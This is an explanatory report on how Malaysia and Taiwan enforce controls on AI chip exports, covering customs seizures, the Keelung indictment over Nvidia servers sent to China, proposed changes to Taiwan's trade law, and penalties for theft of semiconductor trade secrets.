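A free zone is an area where traders can land, store and send on goods without paying import duty. MITI's guideline says that the AI chip rule applies in free zones as well. One of the warning signs it lists is that goods are bound for a free zone and their onward destination is unclear.

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspected a warehouse in the airport's free zone and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as "computer components" and worth an estimated RM52.9 million (about US$13 million). The servers had arrived by air, and customs believes they were about to leave for another Asian country, which it has not named. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) reports that customs is investigating the case under section 12 and has summoned the freight forwarder to assist.

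The second seizure was on 15 October, when officers found 30 servers declared as electric components, also in transit from one Asian country to another. The shipment was worth about RM50 million, or US$12.2 million, according to the Associated Press (2026). The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said the exporter did not have the required permit. She linked the shipment to a syndicate believed to be behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June.

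The October servers were worth roughly US$400,000 each, compared with US$180,000 in the other case. They may have held newer chips or more chips, but customs has not said which models it found in either case.

Customs called in a Malaysian company after each seizure but has announced no charges, so the syndicate, the destination and the motive for the false declarations are all alleged.

The 2017 amendment helps the prosecution in one respect. Section 12 originally covered only exports, and servers in a warehouse have not yet been exported. The amendment extended it to bringing goods into Malaysia in transit, which the Act defines as bringing them in when they are to be taken out again. If the servers were only passing through, that part of the offence was complete when they landed.

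Prosecutors would still have to connect the chips to weapons, or persuade a court that the Directive removed that requirement. A false label suggests that the shipper had something to hide, but it does not show what the chips were for. A case under Malaysia's Customs Act, which punishes false declarations of any kind, might be easier to prosecute, but it would be less serious and would leave the reach of the AI chip rule untested.

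### Does Malaysia have a law against re-exporting chips?

*Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, an article in The Rakyat Post, says the government admits it has no specific laws to stop the physical re-export of chips, but gives no supporting quotation. Customs had already seized two shipments for breaking a rule on such re-exports, and Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo had recently cited that rule as one of Malaysia's existing controls.

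Some of the confusion probably comes from remarks by the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, on 12 November 2026. He said he could not see which law to use against Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. But *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) makes clear that he was talking about a company that buys chips for its own data centre, which is legal. The same day, he said the government was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against the re-export of US-restricted chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

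Both accounts are partly right. Malaysia has a rule on re-exporting AI chips, and customs can seize goods under it, but no Malaysian law makes it a crime to send a chip to China merely because the United States forbids it. If the July 2025 press statement were the whole law, every re-export without a permit would already be an offence, and the review Johari described would make little sense.

### What the government does not know

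Even a well-drafted export rule would be hard to enforce without import records. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres name their end users. On 1 December 2026 Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He said officials needed the names of Nvidia's data-centre customers to record them in a registry and check whether they later shipped the equipment elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

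Customs receives import declarations that name an importer, but tariff codes classify goods in broad groups, and an AI server generally falls under the same code as an ordinary one. Officials searching past declarations by code for H100s would also find many ordinary computers, and they would miss any server declared as "components".

Data centre operators often know little more. Many rent out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines (colocation), and those tenants may rent computing power to others. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the machines, and that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. MITI therefore had no details of the operators' Chinese customers in late November, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb,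 Minister says* (2026).

Colocation can also hide diversion, because a lease makes the chip purchase look genuine to the supplier. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and re-exported them without using them locally, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. He did not name the companies or say how many chips were involved.

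### How a 72-chip rack ended up in Shanghai

The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of connected servers that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and weighs more than a tonne. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte shipped one to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the rack was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Reporters had found its serial numbers in Chinese financing documents. Three days later Gigabyte confirmed that the numbers matched its shipping records but said it did not know how the rack had reached China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

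Gigabyte has not named the customer. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The first chance to stop the diversion was at the sale. Gigabyte says it had the necessary export permits and the customer's written promise not to divert the equipment, though that promise only gave it grounds to complain after a diversion. It sent the rack as a single sample unit, so the order did not match two of MITI's warning signs, large purchases by unknown companies and unusually high numbers of chips. A thorough check of who owned and financed the customer might have revealed a reason for concern.

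The customer needed no licence to import the rack into Malaysia, so Malaysian border officials had no reason to record its serial numbers or ask where it was going. The US licence requirement for Malaysia did not yet exist. No one had to tell the government whether the rack had been installed. An inspector who visited the stated address a month or two later could have found it missing, but only if they had known to look for it.

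Malaysia's last chance to stop the rack was when it left the country. Under the July 2025 Directive, which was already in force, anyone submitting the form would have been asked for the end user and a US licence. A smuggler would not have submitted it, so only a physical search by customs could have found the rack. A smuggler could remove the 18 trays that hold its 72 chips and send them in ordinary crates, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that such a rack was too big and heavy to smuggle easily. How the rack travelled is not public. If it was redirected before it reached Malaysia, Malaysian customs never had a chance to find it.

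After that, only someone in China could have found the rack. As of 30 November, neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted Gigabyte about it.

Registration on arrival, followed by a visit, would have had the best chance of catching this diversion. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to a customer within a few days, but the Malaysian government did not have that information. Without such a record, officials depend on a lucky search at the airport.

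Prosecuting the customer could also be difficult. On the narrow reading of section 12, sending a rack to a commercial data centre in Shanghai is an offence only if the exporter had reason to suspect a weapons-related use. Malaysia's law against cheating might apply if the customer never intended to keep its promise to Gigabyte, but prosecutors would need to prove what the customer intended when it ordered the rack, as Singapore's prosecutors must in the Aperia case.

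The US Entity List might not have helped either. According to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), Gigabyte said its customer was not among the seven companies that BIS added to the list in November. If so, that listing does not prevent the customer from ordering again.

### Malaysia's plans since November 2026

The government's position on Megaspeed changed quickly in November. On the 12th, Johari had no plans to investigate its subsidiary, Speedmatrix. On the 13th, according to The Straits Times, MITI said it had not cleared any company and was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether legally. By the 24th, several agencies were examining Speedmatrix, and Johari was referring questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

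Deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin promised parliament an "independent review in accordance with Malaysian law", Malaysiakini reports. The review has to compare what came in with what went out, which will be difficult for past shipments. Customs may be able to list the permits that MITI issued, but that list would omit smuggled servers, which left without permits. Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan told Bloomberg on 25 November that Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question. That may well be true, but it does not show whether anyone asked for approval or was legally required to.

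Johari has asked the US government and Nvidia to help identify buyers. The US government should soon know much more about new shipments from the paperwork that the November 2026 US rule requires. Nvidia's customer list might be less useful than he hopes, because in a case like the Shanghai rack it might show Gigabyte, while only Gigabyte knew the Malaysian customer. Malaysia would also need the server makers' records, with serial numbers.

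MITI's other main proposal is a law requiring data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The disclosure requirement will cover only chips under US export controls. If the law refers to the US threshold directly, its scope will change whenever BIS changes the threshold, without any decision by Malaysia. The government is drafting this law separately from a broader Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which it expects to introduce in 2027.

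Electricity data would give officials only a rough check on the number of chips. Malaysia has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. In November, 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating, an average of about 25 megawatts each. A GB300 rack uses around 140 kilowatts at full load, or about half of 1% of that average, so officials could not distinguish a missing rack from a week of light use. The method would work better for catching a tenant who had declared thousands of chips but used almost no power.

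Johari has not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers or whether officials would visit the sites. Unless the law requires both, a company could report 72 chips on arrival, remove them and go on reporting 72. At colocation sites, the law would also have to require tenants to report, since the operator may never have seen the invoice. Tan recommends a confidential reporting channel so that operators can identify the affected facilities without exposing clients' business secrets.

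Sim said on 30 November that, in the meantime, the government's instruction to follow the US rules applies to data centres using chips of "five nanometres and below", a measure of how advanced the manufacturing process is. This is a poor substitute for the performance limits in the US rules and MITI's own Directive. Nvidia's A100 is a seven-nanometre chip, so Sim's description leaves it out, but its processing performance of nearly 5,000 exceeds both limits.

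In January 2025, before the AI chip rule existed, MITI consulted companies on 33 amendments to the Strategic Trade Act, which Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* (2025) describes. They would let the ministry update the Strategic Items List without an order in the gazette, require an end-use statement with every permit application, and give enforcement powers to port and aviation officials. They would also make it easier to use digital records as evidence. MITI aimed to have the changes in force by 1 January 2026. There is no public sign that parliament has passed them, and they would not remove the weapons test from section 12.

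The government could close the legal gap without parliament, because a single ministerial order adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List would make it an offence to export them without a permit, whatever the buyer planned to do with them. In July 2025 MITI called the Directive a temporary measure while it considered adding the chips to the list, but more than a year later it had not done so. The list's latest amendment took effect in June 2025, according to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*, and customs still treated the chips as "unlisted items" when it seized the servers a year later. Malaysia's notification of the rule to the WTO uses the same term.

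The Act also lets the minister name buyers as restricted or prohibited end users. Exporters would then need a special permit to send even unlisted goods to a restricted end user, and could not send any goods to a prohibited one. Naming buyers could stop sales to a company known to divert goods without affecting other trade, but Malaysia would have to name Chinese companies publicly, which Beijing would probably resent more than a general permit rule.

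## How is Taiwan making unauthorised AI chip exports a crime?

Taiwan can already send people to prison for exporting certain goods to China without a permit, but as of early December 2026 those goods did not include AI chips or servers. The economics ministry plans to add them by official notice, and legislators from the ruling party want a new article in the law with heavier penalties. In the meantime, prosecutors have to rely on other offences. In the first known case, in the port city of Keelung, they charged people with forgery and breach of trust over 74 AI servers that allegedly went to China.

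### What the Foreign Trade Act punishes

Article 13 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) forbids exporting strategic high-tech commodities without authorisation and requires exporters to declare the use and the end user truthfully. The ministry names the goods and the "restricted regions" in a separate notice, which it can change without asking the legislature. By contrast, if the government restricted trade with a whole country under Article 5, it would have to seek the legislature's approval within a month.

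An earlier version of the notice, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), lists dual-use and military goods and has separate lists for North Korea, Iran and Russia. It also has a catch-all for unlisted goods that might help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. That risk counts as present if the buyer is on the ministry's list of foreign entities or if the deal looks odd, for example because the buyer won't say who will use the goods.

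To get a permit, an exporter normally submits the sale documents and a written assurance about the end use. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), an exporter of imported goods must also attach the original country's approval if that country requires it for re-export.

The penalty for exporting without a permit depends on the destination. If the destination is a restricted region for those goods, Article 27 provides for up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$100,000), or both. Exporting to other destinations without a permit is not a crime under the Act, but trade officials can impose an administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspend the company's trading for up to a year, or cancel its registration as a trader.

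A company can also face a criminal fine for what its employees do. The Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed appeals by both sides in a Foreign Trade Act prosecution of GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte. The case concerned a manager who handled GIGAIPC's foreign sales in 2018. According to the judgment, the company had a duty to train its staff in export rules and check that they complied.

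### Why the law let chips through

China is a restricted region only for 12 kinds of equipment used to turn silicon wafers into chips, such as lithography, etching and cleaning machines. For Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, the ministry restricts more than 10,000 items, according to NOWnews' *立委要求加嚴中國產品出口限制 龔明鑫同意重新盤點*. In July 2026 Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), asked the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, whether this amounted to a back door. Kung agreed to review the 12 items.

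The short list came from an older industrial policy. Liu Wei-lien, head of the International Trade Administration, told legislators in June that it was meant to protect Taiwan's competitive advantage. *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, a report on the United Daily News website, gives Chung's explanation that Taiwanese companies used to send chips to China for assembly into products for the US market, but did not want Chinese competitors to learn how to make the chips. It therefore made sense to block exports of chipmaking machines and allow exports of chips. This policy does nothing to keep finished AI chips out of China.

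To make sending AI chips to China a crime, the ministry would have to both add them to the general list and restrict them for that destination. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, pointed out in November that Taiwan has a separate list of controlled goods for Russia but does not class Russia as a restricted region. An exporter who sends those goods there without a permit therefore risks only the administrative penalties.

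In *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*, 呂 reports that Lin also said Taiwan's list has no equivalent of 3A090, the US export control code for advanced AI chips. Even if a server needs a permit for another reason, such as encryption, sending it to China without one is not a crime under the Act.

### The Huawei and SMIC listing

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of foreign entities, along with hundreds of others in China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar. Taiwanese companies must now get a permit before exporting to them (Liu, 2025, *Taiwan puts companies behind China's AI ambitions on export control list*, CNN). Under the catch-all, they can need a permit even for goods on no control list. But a company that sent Huawei an AI server without a permit would probably face only an administrative fine, because AI servers are not among the 12 items restricted for China.

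Experts told CNN that Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC was largely symbolic. US rules had already led TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in 2020, and they restricted sales to SMIC too. But by listing them, Taiwan set its own restriction on both companies, citing concerns about weapons proliferation and national security. Min-yen Chiang, a fellow at a government-funded think tank in Taipei, said Taiwan was the second country, after the United States, to list them publicly.

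The listing came after reports that chips TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo, had ended up in a Huawei AI processor. A list of named buyers could have prevented this only if Sophgo had been on it. By November 2026 the ministry's list had grown to more than 11,660 entities and individuals, but a smuggler can still use a new company or one with a clean record.

### The Keelung case

The case began when coast guard officers working on a drug-smuggling investigation found evidence that a man was using false documents to export AI servers, according to 聯合新聞網's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*. On 20 May 2026 investigators raided several premises and detained him, a trader and the president of a Taiwanese server company, Flying Tiger Technology. After more raids on 29 June they detained two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary and the chief executive of Albatron, a Supermicro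 distributor. They later detained a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office.

Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger's president and the person in charge of the company planned from February 2025 to resell AI servers at a profit. Flying Tiger was on Nvidia's list of approved buyers. Approved buyers must say who will use the servers and where, promise not to resell them, and allow an inspection if the order is large.

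聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* gives the fullest account of the indictment. On 8 September 2025 the president allegedly filled in a statement for Supermicro that named Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the country where it would install the servers, and stated that the company would not export them to anyone under US sanctions. Two days later, Nvidia and Supermicro staff visited a data centre where Flying Tiger claimed to have rented space. The site did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers, which the defendants allegedly concealed, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Supermicro then agreed to sell Flying Tiger 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

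The servers came in batches of 2, 64 and 64. Prosecutors say the first 66 went to China in early 2026, 16 directly and 50 through Indonesia. Eight more went through Japan and Hong Kong. When the exporter tried to send the last 56 to Japan, customs officers became suspicious and told him to get a permit for strategic high-tech commodities. He allegedly supported his application with a fabricated document. The investigation became public before the trade office had approved the permit, and those 56 servers never left Taiwan.

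On 24 August the Keelung prosecutors indicted eight people over the sale:

| Defendant | Alleged part in the sale | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|
| Manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | Secured Nvidia's approval while hiding problems with the buyer | 5 years |
| Sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary | Helped Flying Tiger prepare for the checks | 5 years |
| Second Supermicro sales manager | Found out about the resale and took a share of the money | 5 years |
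| Head of a trading company | Found a buyer in China | 5 years |
| President of Flying Tiger | Made the false end-user statement | 3 years |
| Project manager at the data-centre company | Helped make the rental look genuine | 3 years |
| Exporter | Shipped the servers and submitted false documents | 18 months |
| Chief executive of Albatron | Advanced the money and found a buyer in China | A light sentence |

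Albatron's chief executive has confessed, according to the prosecutors. The allegations against the others remain unproved. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities, and Supermicro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

Press reports of the case give different numbers, mostly because they count different things. Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China and 56 stayed in Taiwan. Reports after the May arrests, such as The Insider's *Тайвань сделает уголовным преступлением вывоз ИИ-чипов в Китай вслед за ограничениями США*, said the authorities had seized about 50, which was probably an early estimate of the 56.

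According to the Taipei Times, the figure of nine defendants in some reports includes a man whom prosecutors charged in a related case. He allegedly used false invoices to help take about NT$39 million from Albatron. Albatron's chief executive and one of the Supermicro managers are also defendants in that case. Neither the figure of nine nor the lower one includes the person in charge of Flying Tiger, who is on the run and has not been indicted.

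Prosecutors are the source of the widely reported profit of more than NT$600 million, according to 王 (2026) in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. 联合早报's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* reports that their press release puts the profit at US$21,205,531 after subtracting the cost of the servers. The two figures agree at any exchange rate above about NT$28.3 to the dollar. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger's two executives made this profit and that the Supermicro managers received bonuses of about US$63,000 and US$84,000.

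### Why forgery and breach of trust?

Sending the servers to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan, as AFP's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) notes. Prosecutors therefore based the case on the false documents and the harm to Nvidia and Supermicro.

Under Taiwan's criminal code, someone who manages another's affairs commits breach of trust by betraying that duty for gain and causing a loss. The Nvidia and Supermicro managers owed such a duty to their employers, and the code also lets prosecutors charge outsiders who took part. According to the indictment, the two companies suffered reputational damage, falling share prices, compulsory export inspections, and penalties for late deliveries.

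The charges support US policy indirectly. Nvidia and Supermicro vet their buyers largely because US law restricts where the servers may go, but a Taiwanese court only has to decide whether the defendants betrayed the companies or forged documents. Singapore's prosecutors similarly rely on what the buyers told their suppliers.

The approach has similar limits. If Flying Tiger had deceived both suppliers without inside help, prosecutors would have found it much harder to prove breach of trust and might have had only the forgery charge. If a supplier had openly sold the servers to a Chinese customer with honest paperwork, there would have been no crime to prosecute. Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) also says that having to use other laws has limited which cases Taiwan can pursue.

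Weak enforcement was also part of the problem. Customs officers did not stop the 16 servers that went straight to China in January. Those servers held the same chips as the last 56, so if the 56 needed a permit, the 16 probably did too.

### Extending the list by notice

The ministry is inclined to use its existing power under Article 13, according to 聯合新聞網's *經部擴大管制晶片輸陸*. Officials say it will restrict high-end chips and advanced computing products first, reportedly followed by machine tools. Once the ministry lists AI chips and servers as restricted for China, the existing prison terms will apply automatically. Customs officers will also be able to detain AI chips passing through Taiwan's ports or bonded warehouses on their way to China, because Article 13 requires permission for such transit.

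A listing would not ban exports, since the ministry could still grant permits. Listing is also fairly quick. On 17 November 2025 the ministry proposed adding 18 items, including quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, and allowed 60 days for comments, as 聯合新聞網's *經濟部預告：先進半導體設備等18項列入高科技貨品出口管制清單* reports. New controls were in force by February 2026.

Controls on AI chips are taking longer because more agencies are involved. Kung said in June that the National Science and Technology Council would have to decide which chips to control, and that the ministry also had to consult customs and national security officials. Bloomberg reported the same month that Taiwan was likely to set a performance threshold, as the United States does, but was still negotiating with Washington over how much of US policy to adopt.

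### The proposed Article 13-2

Chung and other DPP legislators want to write the control into the Foreign Trade Act. Their bill would add Article 13-2, which describes what needs a permit, and Article 27-3, which sets the penalties. 聯合新聞網's *對陸半導體出口 經濟部：研議擴大管制* outlines the proposal, which differs from a notice in several ways:

| | Notice under Article 13 | Articles 13-2 and 27-3 |
|---|---|---|
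| Who must approve it | The ministry | The legislature |
| Goods | AI chips and advanced computing products first | Certain chips, key wafer materials, components and manufacturing equipment |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 10 years |
| Fine | Up to NT$3 million, with or instead of prison | NT$5–10 million, in addition to prison |
| Shipments through other countries | No specific clause | Same penalties as direct shipments |
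| Confiscation | Under general criminal law | A specific clause on criminal proceeds |

The bill's third-country clause would probably make the most difference. Article 27 punishes sending goods to a restricted region, but 50 of the 74 servers in the Keelung case went to Indonesia first. Under the current wording, a defendant could argue that the export was to Indonesia and that a later seller was responsible for the rest of the journey. The bill would cover resale, transshipment and other indirect routes if the goods end up in China.

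Making confiscation of the profits compulsory would add little, because Taiwan's criminal code already provides for confiscating the proceeds of crime. Once unauthorised export is a crime, courts should be able to take the profits under either proposal.

The bill would also leave a lot to the ministry. It does not define "certain" chips, so somebody would still have to set a threshold. The ministry would publish a list of countries, companies and people that help China evade the controls.

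### Arguments at the November hearing

The legislature's Economics Committee held a public hearing on 2 November 2026. The bill's supporters argued that it made no sense to keep chipmaking machines out of China while letting the best chips in. Wang Guo-chen, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research (CIER), called for higher penalties, as long as they stayed proportionate. He estimated that China's computing power was only about a year behind the rest of the world's and attributed the gap to its chips, which he thought were five to ten years behind. He concluded that controls on chips were worth keeping.

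Several academics and lawyers supported stronger controls but saw no need for a new article. Lin argued that the ministry could fill the gap by publishing a separate list of high-tech goods for China, and that any changes to the law should be made in Article 13. A notice is also easier to update than a statute, according to *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026).

But Lin also said that the ministry cannot raise the maximum penalties by notice, and he thought fines should depend on the value of the goods. He cited a US case in which a Southeast Asian buyer allegedly obtained about US$2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. Even in the much smaller Keelung case, the bill's maximum fine of NT$10 million would be less than 2% of the alleged profit.

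Software and know-how are harder to deal with by notice. The Act defines "goods" to include patents, copyrights and other intellectual property rights attached to the goods, but it does not clearly cover an engineer who emails a chip design. The ministry already controls some technology through its lists, and Lin warned that doing so might go beyond what the Act allows.

The ministry could therefore restrict AI chips by notice first, and the legislature could later amend Article 13 to deal with penalties, indirect routes and technology. The ministry has not opposed the bill and says it respects the legislature's right to propose amendments.

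### Objections from industry and Beijing

TSMC sent three representatives to the hearing, but they did not speak. The Hsinchu Science Park, where many chip companies are based, complained that it was invited too late to collect the companies' views. Chung apologised, according to 聯合新聞網's *綠委擬限制晶片、半導體材料及零組件出口至陸 台積電低調出席公聽會*.

At the hearing, lawyer Tseng Hao-wei said that many exporters do not know whether a foreign customer will resell the goods, and that the law should treat them differently from people who plan a diversion. Kuan Yu-cheng, also a lawyer, added that most Taiwanese companies are small and cannot easily trace their chips through several buyers.

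Taiwan's criminal code already gives exporters some protection. It punishes only intentional conduct unless a law provides otherwise, so an exporter completely deceived by a buyer should not go to prison. However, intent can include foreseeing a diversion and accepting it, so it is arguable whether an exporter who ignored warning signs acted intentionally. Officials can also impose administrative fines for negligence.

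Another lawyer, Cheng Yu-fan, asked what a company could do if officials penalised it at the moment of export. She said a single shipment can be worth US$2–3 million and that losing it could threaten a company's survival. The Act lets a company object to an administrative penalty, and officials must decide within 20 days, but that may be too slow for a supplier with a delivery deadline.

A Taiwanese permit rule would also add to contract manufacturers' work, because Taiwan's rules require the exporter to apply for the permit and declare the end user. Under the November 2026 US rule, the US customers that order chips and servers from these manufacturers apply to BIS for the licence, according to the ministry's statement in 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026).

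The scope of any new controls matters to Taiwan's exporters because chips and electronic components make up more than 80% of what Taiwan sells to China, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). Most of these are not AI chips. Liu Meng-chun, another CIER economist, expects the new controls to cover high-end chips and certain uses rather than all chip exports, according to 联合早报's *台湾研议扩大先进半导体对陆出口管制*. He also doubts that Taiwan can fully enforce them, because its companies operate worldwide.

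Beijing objected to the Huawei and SMIC listing in 2025. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused the DPP of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US" and said this would hurt Taiwan. Restrictions on every customer in China would go much further, and Bloomberg expected Beijing to respond to them.

China's laws against complying with foreign sanctions could also put Taiwanese companies and their staff at risk. New rules from April 2026 extend those laws to conduct abroad. Wu Chia-hsun of CIER warned that Taiwanese engineers living in cities such as Shanghai could face legal action or a ban on leaving China. Wang told the hearing not to fear economic pressure, because Chinese provinces need to export rare earths and China buys few Taiwanese farm products. That may be right about trade, but it does not reduce the legal risk to Taiwanese engineers in China.

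Taiwan's government has its own doubts about restricting chip exports. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's office there, but reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon.

### What would it take to match the US rule?

The ministry says Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States means it is to keep its export rules consistent with US ones, especially the foreign direct product rule. 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？* reports this as part of a wider plan to control exports for national security as well as to prevent the spread of weapons.

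Taiwan does not need a foreign direct product rule for chips made in its own factories, because it can control their export. To match the US rule, Taiwan would mainly have to control the same goods, buyers and onward sales.

To control the goods, Taiwan would need equivalents of two US export control codes, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The US controls also cover other products that contain the chips, and related software and technology, according to Holland & Knight.

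Taiwan would also have to decide whether to ask exporters for a US licence. Its regulations already require exporters to get the original country's approval before re-exporting imported goods, if that country demands it. This rule does not appear to cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because they are not imported, even though US law may require a licence to export them. Closing this gap would let Taiwan refuse a permit when an exporter lacks a BIS licence.

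The US rules on buyers are harder for Taiwan to match, because they cover companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, while Taiwan's prison terms depend on the region where the goods are going. If a Taiwanese company sends an AI server to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, it needs a US licence, but it has not exported anything to China. The bill's list of parties under Chinese control might cover such a buyer, depending on what the final text forbids.

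US law also continues to apply to a chip after it has left Taiwan. If a Malaysian customer honestly buys a server for its own use and decides a year later to sell it to China, it needs US permission. Article 13 covers trade into, out of and through Taiwan, so the Malaysian customer would probably not be breaking Taiwanese law. The bill's third-country clause would not easily cover the exporter either, because the exporter had not planned the diversion. Taiwan could claim jurisdiction over such resales, but that would be the same extraterritorial claim that critics object to in the US rule. It is more likely to limit itself to controlling exports from Taiwan.

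Taiwan would also have to keep up with US changes. BIS's latest rule took effect three days after it was published on 16 November 2026, whereas Taiwan normally allows 60 days for comments on a change to its list. Taiwan could avoid the delay by referring directly to the US list, but a US agency could then change the scope of a Taiwanese crime within days.

Even if controls on goods matched perfectly, Chinese customers could still rent computing power abroad, a gap in border controls that the ministry acknowledged in November.

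### Where the list and the bill stand

On 6 December 2026 the ministry said it was still studying how to extend the controls and was discussing this with companies, according to Reuters' *Taiwan working with US to investigate transshipment of AI servers to China* (2026). It gave no date for a new notice. It was also cooperating with the United States on suspected transshipment, and several cases were under judicial investigation. The ministry had held 18 information sessions for companies that year.

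The legislature does not appear to have voted on the bill. The DPP does not have a majority, so the bill needs opposition votes. The ministry can issue a notice without them, so any new criminal offence will probably come from the ministry first.

Neither change could apply to earlier exports, because Taiwan's criminal code does not allow retroactive punishment. If investigators find other AI servers that went to China before the new rules take effect, prosecutors will still have to rely on charges such as forgery.

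## How do chipmaking states punish the theft of semiconductor technology?

In Taiwan, sending an AI server to China without permission is not yet a crime in itself, but an engineer who leaks how to make its chips can go to prison for up to 12 years. South Korea and the Netherlands also jail people who hand over chip technology. These governments protect companies such as TSMC and Samsung mainly for their own reasons, so their cases are a useful comparison with the slow prosecutions for chip smuggling.

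### How theft differs from diversion

A chipmaker has a strong reason to catch whoever leaks its manufacturing process, because the leak can let a competitor skip years of costly trial and error. By contrast, a supplier that sells a server to a dishonest buyer still gets paid, and its losses, such as the damage to reputation alleged in the Keelung case, come later and are less obvious.

A chipmaking state is also well placed to punish theft. Investigators may need records from several countries to prove that a server reached China, whereas stolen files often leave traces on the victim's own computers, and the suspects' colleagues may still work at the company. Because copying a secret can be a crime by itself, prosecutors can also prove that an engineer did so without having to visit the factory that used the secret.

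A state also has a different interest in punishing theft than in enforcing export controls. US officials decide which chips are too powerful for China, but Taiwan decides for itself which technologies it must protect. A leak is also harder to undo than a smuggled shipment. Customs officers can seize a shipment at the airport, and BIS can try to stop the next one by listing the buyer, but no one can take back an etching technique once a foreign chipmaker's engineers have learned it.

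### Taiwan's National Security Act

Taiwan's legislature created two offences in May 2022 by amending the National Security Act. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that they came into force only in December 2023, after the National Science and Technology Council had published a list of protected technologies.

Under Taiwan's National Security Act, a technology is a "national core key technology" if it passes a two-part test. First, its loss to a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile force abroad would seriously harm Taiwan's national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. Second, either Taiwan needs to control it because of international agreements, defence or the protection of critical infrastructure, or it can give Taiwan a leading technology or greatly strengthen an important industry. A technology with no military use can therefore qualify on economic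 grounds.

The council's first list had 22 technologies in defence, aerospace, agriculture, semiconductors, and information and communications, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The list included processes for making chips at 14 nanometres and below. The government later added ten more technologies, as Chuang and Hsiao report in *Taiwan tightens tech export controls, adds 10 key technologies to protection list*.

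The offences cover only trade secrets, which leaves out much of what an engineer knows about a listed technology. In Taiwan, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the field, has economic value because it is secret, and has been reasonably protected by its owner. The Act forbids stealing such secrets, and copying, using or disclosing them without authority. It also forbids keeping them after the owner has asked for them to be deleted, or knowingly acquiring them from someone who has broken these rules.

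The penalty depends on whom the person was acting for and where the secret was meant to end up:

| | Economic espionage | Use of core secrets abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Link to another country | Acting for a foreign state, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile force, or for a body it set up or controls | Intending that someone use the secret in a foreign country, China, Hong Kong or Macau |
| Prison term | 5–12 years | 3–10 years |
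| Additional fine | NT$5–100 million (about US$160,000–3.2 million) | NT$5–50 million |

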